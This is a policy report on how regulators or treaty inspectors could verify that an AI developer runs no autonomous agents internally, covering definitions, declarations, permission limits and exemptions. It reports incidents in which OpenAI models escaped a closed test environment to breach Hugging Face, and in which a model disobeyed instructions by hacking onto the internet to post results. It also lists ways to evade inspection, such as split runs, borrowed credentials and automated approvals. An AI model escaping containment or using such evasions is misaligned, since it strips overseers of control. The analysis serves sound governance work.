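# How outsiders could verify that an AI developer runs no autonomous agents internally

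## What internal agents are and why outsiders cannot see them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. An AI tool answers a question or performs one bounded step when a person asks, and then stops. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to adopt a tool-only rule, which would permit tools and forbid agents, through law, treaty or company commitments. No government has enacted such a rule, and no existing inspectorate could enforce one.

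In this report, the developer is the company that would have to comply, and the verifier is the outside body that checks on it, which could be a regulator, an auditor or, under a treaty, another state's inspectors. Internal deployment, the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, is much harder to check than the products a developer sells. By 2026 the leading developers were using agents internally on a large scale, mostly to write software and run AI research, and nearly everything the public knew about this use came from the developers.

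### One model, afternoon and night

An engineer at an AI developer who asks a coding model why a test fails is using the model as a tool. The model reads the lines she pasted in, suggests that a variable is empty, and stops. She decides whether to believe it, types the fix and runs the test herself.

At seven in the evening she gives the same model a list of forty bugs to fix, with permission to edit files and run programs, and goes home. The model opens the first bug, changes a file, runs the tests, reads the error message, tries a different change, and moves on to the next bug when the tests pass. It may start more copies of itself to work in parallel. The model works as an agent for fourteen hours, with nobody approving its actions until she returns at nine the next morning.

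The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds, were the same at four o'clock and at midnight. The engineer added a loop around the model that carries out its output and feeds the result back in, gave it some permissions, and then left.

The industry went through the same change over about three years. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes staff in 2023 copying snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. In 2025 they had coding agents that edited whole files, and in 2026 agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. One of the essay's anecdotes resembles the overnight list. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it a little text and access to the computing cluster.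 Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

The literature defines internal deployment a little more narrowly than this section does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that the system must be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. A tool-only rule should drop the word "exclusively". Otherwise, if a developer sells a coding product and also runs it overnight on its own research, the definition would not cover the overnight run, which the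 rule is meant to prevent.

### How much internal use there is

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But the company's estimates vary. In January a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was 70 to 90 percent, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership puts it above 90 percent when scripts and experimental code are included. A verifier would learn little about agents from these percentages, because they don't distinguish code that an engineer accepted as a suggestion from code that an agent wrote on its own.

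A count of agents is more useful, and Anthropic published one in September. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform, according to the Reuters account in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran, and blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week afterward for more automated review, and about 50 of those went to a human.

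Nobody can approve a billion actions a month one at a time, so these systems are agents by the definition above. Anthropic describes them more cautiously, saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, by an index the company created, and does none of it fully autonomously. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who sets a task and supervises it from a distance keeps the work from being "fully autonomous" without approving individual steps.

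OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wrote that people still set the priorities and judge the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organization was by then logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, whereas in June agents had contributed less than people.

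OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the list prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. OpenAI estimates that agents finished on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users.

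All of this is self-reported, and the developers attach caveats. Anthropic says that its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but adds in the same essay that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found over an 11-week investigation that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Some of METR's other evidence was still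 self-reported by staff. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Whatever the counting method, these figures come from companies that can legally use agents and boast about them to investors. Under a tool-only rule, the same companies would have a strong incentive to undercount their agents or call them something else. The 2026 disclosures establish that internal use is large, but they are poor evidence that developers would keep disclosing it once it was forbidden.

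### What a released product gives away

If a developer sold an agent in violation of a tool-only rule, a verifier could buy a subscription, give the product a list of tasks and watch whether it ever stopped to check with the user. Customers would also have invoices and logs. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as signals available once a system is released, even if its developer doesn't cooperate.

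Outsiders can measure the use of released tools without the seller's help. According to Fortune, a study in the journal *Science* found that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Sellers can measure more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that the longest unattended sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. That figure comes from the developer, but customers have records of their own sessions that could contradict it.

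When a company uses an AI system internally, there is no outside customer, and the company itself pays for the use, tests the system and keeps the logs. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist, what they can do or what they are for. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of people from AI companies, government and academia, reaches much the same view. It describes public knowledge of automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". It also reports that companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

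So outsiders usually see an older generation of models. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October and were behind the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that counting the additional internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who holds that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

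Knowing which model a developer uses, or testing its public version, would not tell a verifier much either, because the version used internally is different. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards, and that staff can rewrite the standing instructions, connect new software and let one system call on others. An internal research system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. It may also change from week to week because it isn't tied to a release schedule.

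When a developer gives an outsider access, that outsider learns more than everyone else does. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a respectable reason, but a company with something to hide could give it too.

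### Two slow disclosures

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the models, which included an unreleased one, were being tested for hacking ability without their usual guardrails when they escaped from their isolated environment. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its August "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report".

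A week is not long for a computer intrusion, but this case was about as visible as internal activity gets. A victim outside the company had noticed the damage and said so publicly, yet the attribution still had to come from the developer. OpenAI did not know at first either. A company can only declare the agent activity it is aware of, so an honest declaration from OpenAI that week would have been wrong. A tool-only rule would also probably exempt safety tests in closed environments, so the models would have been running lawfully until they got out.

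The other delay was much longer. An unreleased OpenAI model that had been told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them to GitHub. OpenAI took the model out of internal use, logged its misbehavior, improved the safeguards and put it back to work. Transformer calculates that the public learned of the episode at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after OpenAI had publicized the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning any trouble. The GitHub post did not shorten the delay, because a file of benchmark scores does not identify the system that posted it.

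Both episodes became known because something left the company's own machines. An agent that fixes forty bugs overnight and stays on those machines harms no one and leaves no stray files for outsiders to find. The delays of 2026 therefore understate how long outsiders would take to learn about ordinary internal use, which they might never discover.

### Why this is the hardest case for a tool-only rule

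The argument that internal use would strain a tool-only rule more than anything else rests on five claims. Some are stronger than others, and several depend on how many agents the developer is running.

Developers can now use the same model as a tool or as an autonomous agent, so inspecting its weights can show a verifier what it could do, but not whether it ran as an agent or how many agents ran. Earlier models were not competent enough to be worth running unsupervised. Anthropic says that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. Nobody would have left Opus 3 to fix forty bugs unsupervised. In principle, a verifier could clear a developer whose models all failed at long tasks, but no leading developer is in that position.

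The software that turns a model into an agent can also be small. At its simplest, it is a loop that sends the model the state of the task, runs the command the model returns, appends the result and repeats. One engineer could write that in an afternoon and delete it before an inspection. Running 30,000 agents takes more software. Anthropic has a platform for them, a monitor that screens each action before it runs, and a second monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. Software of that kind has maintainers and a history, so a company that depends on agents would find them harder to hide than one that runs only a handful.

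Lawful coding tools make internal agents harder to detect. A tool that answers engineers' questions uses the same model, chips and codebase as an agent, and the finished work may be indistinguishable. The difference is how much human attention goes into it. An engineer who reads and approves each step can get through only so many in a day. When agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, and OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more at once, it is no longer believable that engineers approve every step. Heavy use would therefore look suspicious in aggregate, even if each piece of work looked innocent. Twenty agents among a thousand busy engineers would not stand out in this way.

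Developers also have incentives to use agents internally. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even where they see the effects as undesirable. Stix and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which a company that automates its own research pulls further ahead and may then cut back on external releases to protect its lead. In a survey for the November report, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Anthropic's output figures are consistent with agents being this useful. Code merged per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked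 alone for longer.

Two facts weaken this point. METR found that people remain in charge of the research at Anthropic and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant. A developer might therefore keep part of the benefit under a tool-only rule, depending on how much assistance the rule allowed. Developers have also chosen to give up some speed, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the model that had posted to GitHub.

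Widespread use of agents, if anything, strengthens the temptation, because a company whose staff have reorganized their work around agents has more to lose by stopping. But the more valuable uses also tend to be easier to detect. Doubling the pace of research takes a great many agents and the computing capacity to run them, which is what a verifier is most likely to notice. The worrying exceptions are narrow, high-value jobs. For example, monitoring a training run overnight, the task at which OpenAI's agents do best, may need very few agents.

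Finally, all the witnesses work for the developer. They often hold its shares and may sincerely share its views. Even an outsider with full access can disagree with them about the same facts. METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without METR's review, the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

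<br>

Widespread use ought to help the verifier most here, because it takes only one person to reveal a secret that a whole research department shares. But agents also reduce the number of people who know about any particular piece of work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic has fallen on the internal channel where OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help, and that one team has reportedly closed its human-staffed support sessions. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay regrets that colleagues no longer ask one another for small favors. Through those favors, people also learned what their colleagues were working on. In a heavily automated company, many people would know that agents were in use, but perhaps only one could say what a given agent had done on a given night.

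A verifier with real access would have a good deal of evidence if a developer used agents as heavily as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. A small group using a capable model and a short script for one valuable task would still be hard to detect.

### What the tool-only proposals say about internal use

Two proposals have done most to define the tool-only idea, though neither began as a plan for inspecting companies. In the essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes restricting systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow AI with only one or two of these properties under lighter rules. He would cap training computation at 10²⁷ operations per model and the rate at which a system may run at 10²⁰ operations per second. Below the caps, he would regulate in tiers, with the strictest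 requirements for systems that combine all three properties.

A cap on computation is attractive here because it applies in the same way whether or not a system has customers. But it limits size, and a coding agent working through a list of bugs can run far below it. The internal use described in this section would therefore have to be covered by the tiers. Applying them requires someone to judge how autonomous a system is as its developer actually uses it, which cannot be done by counting operations. Aguirre's duties also attach partly to deployment, so "deployment" would have to include internal use. This is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

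"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would consist of a model of the world, which generates theories to explain observations, and a machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would indicate how uncertain their outputs are. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and to serve as a guardrail that assesses what other AI agents propose to do.

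The plan therefore includes using the AI internally as a research tool. The design also tries to address the problem with weights directly, by aiming for a model with no disposition to act. But a developer can ask a system that answers questions well which command would bring a task closest to completion. A short program can run that command, report the result and ask again. How good an agent this would make is an open question, and depends on the surrounding software, which the developer controls. Neither Bengio's paper nor Aguirre's essay works out how an outsider would establish that nobody inside the company had written such a program.

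Most of the people who have thought hardest about internal deployment do not propose banning agents. Stix and colleagues recommend tests for deceptive behavior before internal use, limits on which employees may use the most capable systems, an oversight board, and confidential reports to government, all for companies that would continue automating their research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's own essay calls for a mechanism for the world to verifiably pause AI development. Such a pause differs from a tool-only rule, but inspectors would visit the same buildings to verify either one.

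## Defining the prohibited use so that it can be checked

An inspector enforcing a law against "autonomous agents" at an AI developer would not know what to look for. Autonomy comes in degrees, and computers don't record it. An inspector couldn't observe goals either, since an overnight assignment and a question about a failing test both reach the model as text. Defining an agent as a system that takes many steps without approval helps, but it leaves "many", "step" and "approval" undefined, and the developer's lawyers would interpret each term in the developer's favor.

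An inspector could apply a rule whose conditions leave traces in ordinary records. The rule could limit how many actions a model takes between human approvals, how long it runs unattended, and whether it has permission to change code or infrastructure, start training runs, or call other models. No government has set limits of this kind, so the numbers used here, such as ten actions or thirty minutes, are only examples.

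### One coding model in four configurations

An engineer with forty bugs to fix could use the same coding model in four ways. As autocomplete, it suggests the rest of a line while she types, and she accepts or ignores it. As a chat assistant, it explains why a test fails, and she makes the fix herself. As a supervised assistant, it proposes one action at a time, such as editing a file or running a test, and proceeds only when she clicks "yes". As an unattended worker, it goes through the whole list overnight, running commands without asking her.

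A supervised assistant and an unattended agent may be the same program with one setting changed. A tool-only rule has to distinguish between them, and it should still let engineers use autocomplete, a chat window and preferably the supervised assistant.

### What each condition would catch and miss

Counting actions between approvals comes closest to the purpose of the rule. An action here is anything a program does on instructions in the model's output, such as opening a file or sending a message. The supervised assistant takes one action per approval. The unattended worker might take 2,000 in a night without approval, and the log would show a clear breach of a ten-action limit. The limit can't be much lower than ten, because a chat assistant may search the web several times before answering one question. To get around the limit, a developer could have the model write a script of 300 commands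 and request approval to run it as one action. If the script's course is fixed when the engineer approves it, it is an ordinary program, but if it calls the model to decide what to do next, it is an agent, and each call should count as a new action.

A time limit is easier to check, because sessions have a beginning and an end, and a model editing files overnight is easy to notice. But clock time is a poor measure of work. Anthropic estimates that Claude traced the crashing training jobs in a small fraction of the time a person would have needed. With a thirty-minute limit, the engineer could give each of her forty bugs to a separate copy of the model and have them all fixed in twenty minutes. She could also have a single copy write down its progress after 29 minutes, then stop it and start a new copy that reads the note. The limit would need to cover the total time of all copies working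 on an assignment. It would also need to exempt a model that thinks about a proof for an hour or labels a million documents overnight, since neither is choosing what to do next.

The other three conditions concern what a model may do, whether or not anyone is watching. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies keep "AI permission lists", which set out the actions AI systems may take and how much human review each one needs. Its examples include modifying production code, starting training runs and deploying models. The paper considers such lists fairly feasible because a company that uses agents must already make these decisions. It proposes the lists to measure automation, but a legislator could turn an entry into a prohibition.

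If the prohibited use were defined by write access, an inspector would look for accounts that let a model change shared code or reconfigure servers. A complete ban on such access would also cover supervised assistants that edit files when an engineer approves, and the simple bots that many software teams use to update their dependencies. A narrower ban would let models edit a private copy of the code but not merge the result into the shared version. An unattended agent could still fix forty bugs in a private copy overnight, and an engineer could merge all the fixes the next morning with one click. She could also run the model under her own account, so that the records attribute its changes to her.

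Whether agents may start training runs matters most to people who worry that agents will build their own successors. A computing cluster's job scheduler records which account submitted each job, so an inspector would look for training jobs submitted by a model's account. A ban on models starting runs would also prohibit some harmless automation, such as a model that restarts a crashed run. A developer could evade the ban by letting an agent design fifty experiments and having a person submit the whole batch.

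*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a reason not to exempt small experiments. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a standard AI chip, would provide.

A ban on calling other models targets delegation, in which one agent splits up a job and hands the pieces to others. An inspector would look for model-run programs that hold credentials for the servers where other models run. Lawful products would have such credentials too, because some assistants pass easy questions to a cheaper model, and many developers use one model to screen another's output for danger. Agents could also coordinate without calling each other, by leaving messages in a shared file.

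Applied to the engineer's forty bugs, the five conditions draw the line in quite different places.

| Example rule | Autocomplete | Chat assistant | Supervised assistant | Unattended worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten actions between approvals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| At most thirty minutes unattended | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless split into short runs |
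| No write access for models | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No right to start training runs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No right to call other models | Allowed | Allowed, unless it uses a helper model | Allowed | Allowed, if one copy works alone |

Only the limits on actions and time distinguish a supervised assistant from an agent left to work unattended overnight, and checking either limit depends on knowing whether a person was paying attention. The permission rules are easier to check, but they either forbid too much or miss the overnight agent. A workable rule would combine the two kinds, perhaps by limiting the number of actions between approvals and requiring a named person to approve each merge into shared code, each training run and each new copy of a model. An inspector could then find some breaches by checking what the models' accounts can do.

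### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose fixing the forty bugs takes 2,000 commands. If the engineer spends twenty seconds reading each one, approving them takes eleven hours, and she might as well have fixed the bugs herself. If she clicks "yes" every second without reading, she finishes in just over half an hour. The assistant is then effectively unsupervised even though she is sitting there, but the log shows 2,000 approvals and no breach.

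Developers would be under a lot of pressure to work this way. The Next Web reports that human review of code is already the constraint at Anthropic, as Claude writes more of it. Anthropic's agents made roughly a billion decisions in August. Approving them at ten seconds each would have taken more than 16,000 people working eight hours a day on nothing else. A developer that wanted to keep its agents could hire contractors to click through the approvals, or automate the clicking. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory and that companies may grant exceptions easily, so that the permissions on paper don't match the practice.

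The law would therefore have to say that only a person can approve an action, and that the person must be able to understand the action and be accountable for it. It could also cap the number of approvals per person per hour. Approval times are useful evidence, but a program that clicks "approve" can insert random pauses. A low refusal rate doesn't prove much either, since a good model may rarely propose anything worth refusing.

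Planted errors would be a better test. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage its work and measure how often the company's oversight catches it. A verifier could check approvals in a similar way, by slipping in a command that deletes a test instead of fixing the bug. If the engineers keep approving such commands, their approvals are worthless, regardless of what the log records. The developer would have to cooperate, and the staff couldn't know when to expect the planted commands.

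The definition also has to specify whether people approve individual actions or whole plans. An engineer who reads a one-paragraph plan for fixing a bug, then lets the model take thirty actions to carry it out, may exercise better judgment than one who approves each action separately. A limit of ten actions between approvals would forbid the first arrangement and permit the second. Raising the limit would allow approval by plan, but the approved plan could be as vague as "fix the forty bugs".

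### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A regulator could judge how much of the work AI does, rather than count actions. The scale developers are most likely to offer comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks, but its entry for computer scientists is too general to help much in tracking the automation of AI research. Epoch AI made a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each task.

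The ratings run from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At 5 it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

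In September, Anthropic adopted these levels, which it calls AL0 to AL5, for a prototype named the R&D Automation Index. It published its method at the same time, and IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarizes it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL levels.

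By this measure, Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Mint adds that more than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. None of it reached AL5, the level at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

On this scale, the engineer's autocomplete and chat assistant would probably rate a 2, and her supervised assistant a 3. The unattended worker would rate only a 4, even though it works fourteen hours without her, because she set the task and checks the results in the morning. So a company could run such a worker every night, in violation of a tool-only rule, and still truthfully report that it has no fully autonomous AI.

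The index is better evidence than the survey of model use that came before it. That survey appeared in Anthropic's February risk report, and METR (2026), reviewing the report's section on automated research, found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. The index uses work records, which are less likely to be wrong by accident than people's impressions of their own productivity.

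Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and asks readers to correct them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index also covers only research and development, so an agent that manages the company's operations would not appear in it.

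### Could an automation scale be a legal threshold?

A law could forbid all work at AL4 and above, or cap its share. Both rules would depend heavily on the boundary between "close human direction" at AL3 and "supervises" at AL4, which is a matter of opinion. The developer could reclassify AL4 work as AL3 by describing the same supervision as closer. Forbidding AL3 work too would avoid that dispute, but it would also forbid the supervised assistant and more than nine-tenths of Anthropic's current research and development.

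A cap on the share would also permit some agents, which a tool-only rule is supposed to forbid, and at a large developer even a small share could mean a great many. The developer might lower the percentage by adding more human tasks to the list. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over nearly all research tasks while progress was still limited by one human job, such as setting the direction. Automating that last job might speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the metric. They also expect that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic had no such reason to keep the figure low in September, when it published the index to show how fast things were changing.

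Company thresholds have proved hard to apply even with good access, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold showed. In its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company facing a penalty would choose the interpretation that kept it below the threshold.

The index would be more useful as a trigger for inspection. A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is a good reason to inspect, even if the exact figures are unreliable. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor metrics like these. They could re-rate a random sample of tasks by hand and check whether their levels match Claude's.

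### Restricting uses, permissions or models

The law can forbid a use, such as running a model as an agent. It can also forbid giving a model certain permissions, such as the right to merge code, or forbid certain models altogether.

Restricting uses fits the rule's purpose best and covers workarounds the drafters didn't anticipate. For example, an engineer who splits a night's work into 29-minute pieces has still run an agent. But to prove it, an inspector has to reconstruct what happened that night and then argue that it counted as running an agent. With a restriction on permissions, the inspector can check what an account is allowed to do without knowing how anyone has used it. However, permissions separate prohibited from acceptable uses less precisely, as the engineer's bugs showed, and a determined developer can get around the restriction by lending a model a human's credentials.

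Restricting models looks simplest, since the inspector would only have to check which models are running. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this option for an international agreement that would forbid certain AI research, which differs from a tool-only rule. Regulators could keep a blocklist of forbidden models or an allowlist of approved ones. Scher leans toward the allowlist because it is hard to show that a model cannot do the prohibited work. A model that fails a test may succeed with better instructions or a little more training, and some models can increasingly detect that they are being tested. An allowlist would require a developer to make the case for a model before running it, whereas a blocklist would leave every unexamined model lawful by default.

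The allowlist doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which models go on it. Scher suggests filtering a model's training data, making it "unlearn" dangerous skills, training it to refuse, or testing it for the prohibited ability. He says all of these methods currently have serious weaknesses. Under a stricter approach he mentions, code could make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability.

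A list of approved models would not work for a tool-only rule. A model that can explain a failing test well can probably also fix bugs overnight, so a list that excluded every potential agent would also exclude the best lawful coding tools. A list that included those models would not stop an engineer from turning one into an agent by changing one setting. Approving a model together with its surrounding software and permissions would make more sense. The coding model would then be lawful only in programs the verifier had approved, such as a chat window or a supervised assistant. Checking that the developer's chips run only the approved combinations is a separate, hard technical problem.

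Of the three approaches, routine inspections should rely mainly on restricting permissions, because this gives inspectors something definite to find. The law should also keep the prohibition on use, so that a developer who respects every permission but still runs agents has broken the law. An allowlist is worth adding mainly because it limits the number of models and programs that inspectors have to understand.

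### Exempt uses

If a developer were allowed no agents at all, one log of an agent at work would prove a breach. Once the law exempts some uses, the inspector also has to work out whether the logged use is exempt. Each exemption therefore makes the rule harder to check, but a rule without any would be unworkable.

Safety testing is the most obvious case for an exemption, because nobody can find out how a model behaves as an agent without running it as one, and the verifier would want to know. But a test can also be useful work. A developer could take forty real bugs, call them a benchmark, let the model fix them in a closed environment and then copy the fixes into its products. The exemption should forbid any use of the output apart from the test results, and inspectors would need to compare what came out of the test environment with what later appeared in the codebase. Closed environments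 can also fail, as happened when OpenAI's models got out of one and broke into Hugging Face.

The law should not exempt safety research done by agents merely because its purpose is good. According to Mint, about 12 percent of the computing power behind AI-driven research and development at Anthropic went to safety work in one week of July. An exemption would keep all of that work lawful, and an inspector would have to judge whether each project was really about safety, even though the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable.

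Training raises a similar problem. Developers improve coding models by letting them attempt tasks, run the tests and learn from the results, which involves a huge number of actions that no person approves. Forbidding this would probably make lawful tools worse, but allowing it would leave many agents running on the same chips that the inspector is checking for illegal ones. A limited exemption could require artificial tasks and forbid any connection to the company's real code, but developers like to train on realistic tasks, and the most realistic ones are copies of their own work.

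The law would also have to allow automated defenses. Anthropic's monitor blocks some agent actions before any person is involved, and a system that responds to a break-in may need to shut down a server within seconds. A narrow exemption could let such systems block, isolate and report, but not write code or start new work. Because a defensive system would need access to almost everything, inspectors would have to confirm that it has no other powers.

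Emergency use is harder to limit. If a service fails at three in the morning, a developer will want a model to start repairing it before the engineers are awake. The law could allow this for a few hours and require a report to the verifier the next day. An emergency every night would attract attention, but a developer might be able to report one every month without being questioned.

Many ordinary programs use a model for one step in a fixed sequence. A program might collect the night's error messages, send them to a model to be summarized, and email the summary to the team. This program is not an agent, even though no person approves each step, because a person chose the steps in advance. It becomes one if the model can decide what happens next. An inspector would have to read the program to tell the difference, and a developer may have thousands of such programs.

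The draft agreement Scher works from separates banned research from controlled research, which organizations may do under monitoring. A tool-only rule could make exemptions easier to police by treating every exempt use as controlled and requiring the developer to register its purpose, model, permissions and end date before it starts. Scher argues that registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for deliberate violators to claim a misunderstanding. Registering agent runs would also mean that inspectors didn't have to guess at motives, because any unregistered run would be a breach, whatever its purpose. A dishonest developer could still register a safety test and use it for something else, so someone would have to check samples of the registered runs against their descriptions.

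## Getting a declaration and the legal right to check it

Inspectors need a list of an AI developer's models, computers and accounts to compare with what they find on site. The developer has to supply that list in a signed declaration, and the law has to give someone the right to check it. As of December 2026, four laws require developers to report something about their internal use of AI, or soon will. All four deal with the risks of that use, but none requires a developer to state whether it runs agents.

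### What the declaration must contain

The declaration has to cover every model in internal use, including unreleased models and altered versions of released ones. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a "system card" before deploying a model internally, describing its capabilities, test results and safety measures, and share it with selected government agencies. A verifier could start with these cards, but the same model can be used as a tool or as an agent, so each entry in the declaration also has to describe the program around the model and the limits on it.

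The developer would also list its computing sites and the capacity it rents from cloud companies. Rented capacity is easy to leave out, because an engineer could run a few bug-fixing agents overnight on a cloud account that he or she pays for with a credit card. The developer would also list the accounts through which models act, with their permissions, and the exempt uses, with their purposes and end dates. Each entry needs to name a person responsible for it, so that inspectors have someone to interview.

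An entry for the supervised assistant that proposes bug fixes one at a time might look like this. The company and the figures are imaginary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Coder 5, internal version of May 12; customers have the version of March 3 |
| Program and limits | Editor assistant; at most ten actions between approvals; stops when the engineer logs out |
| Where it runs | 900 chips at the Oregon site; up to 200 more from one cloud provider |
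| Accounts | 640, one per engineer; each may edit a private copy of the code, but may not merge code, start training runs or call other models |
| Exempt uses | Safety test 17: same model running as an agent in a closed environment on 40 chips; ends June 30 |
| Person responsible | Head of developer tools; her deputy on nights and weekends |
| Completeness | "No model acts at this company through an account missing from this declaration" |

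The most important part of the declaration is the developer's statement that it is complete. An inspector who finds an undeclared account then doesn't have to prove that an autonomous agent was using it, because omitting the account was already a breach. Without that statement, the declaration is only a list of lawful uses and gives no evidence about anything else.

A strict rule of this kind would also punish honest mistakes, because a developer may not know what all of its agents are doing. OpenAI didn't during the Hugging Face attack. The law could let developers correct an entry without penalty before an inspector finds the error. A dishonest developer might then claim to discover an undeclared agent whenever an inspection was due, so repeated corrections should lead to an inspection.

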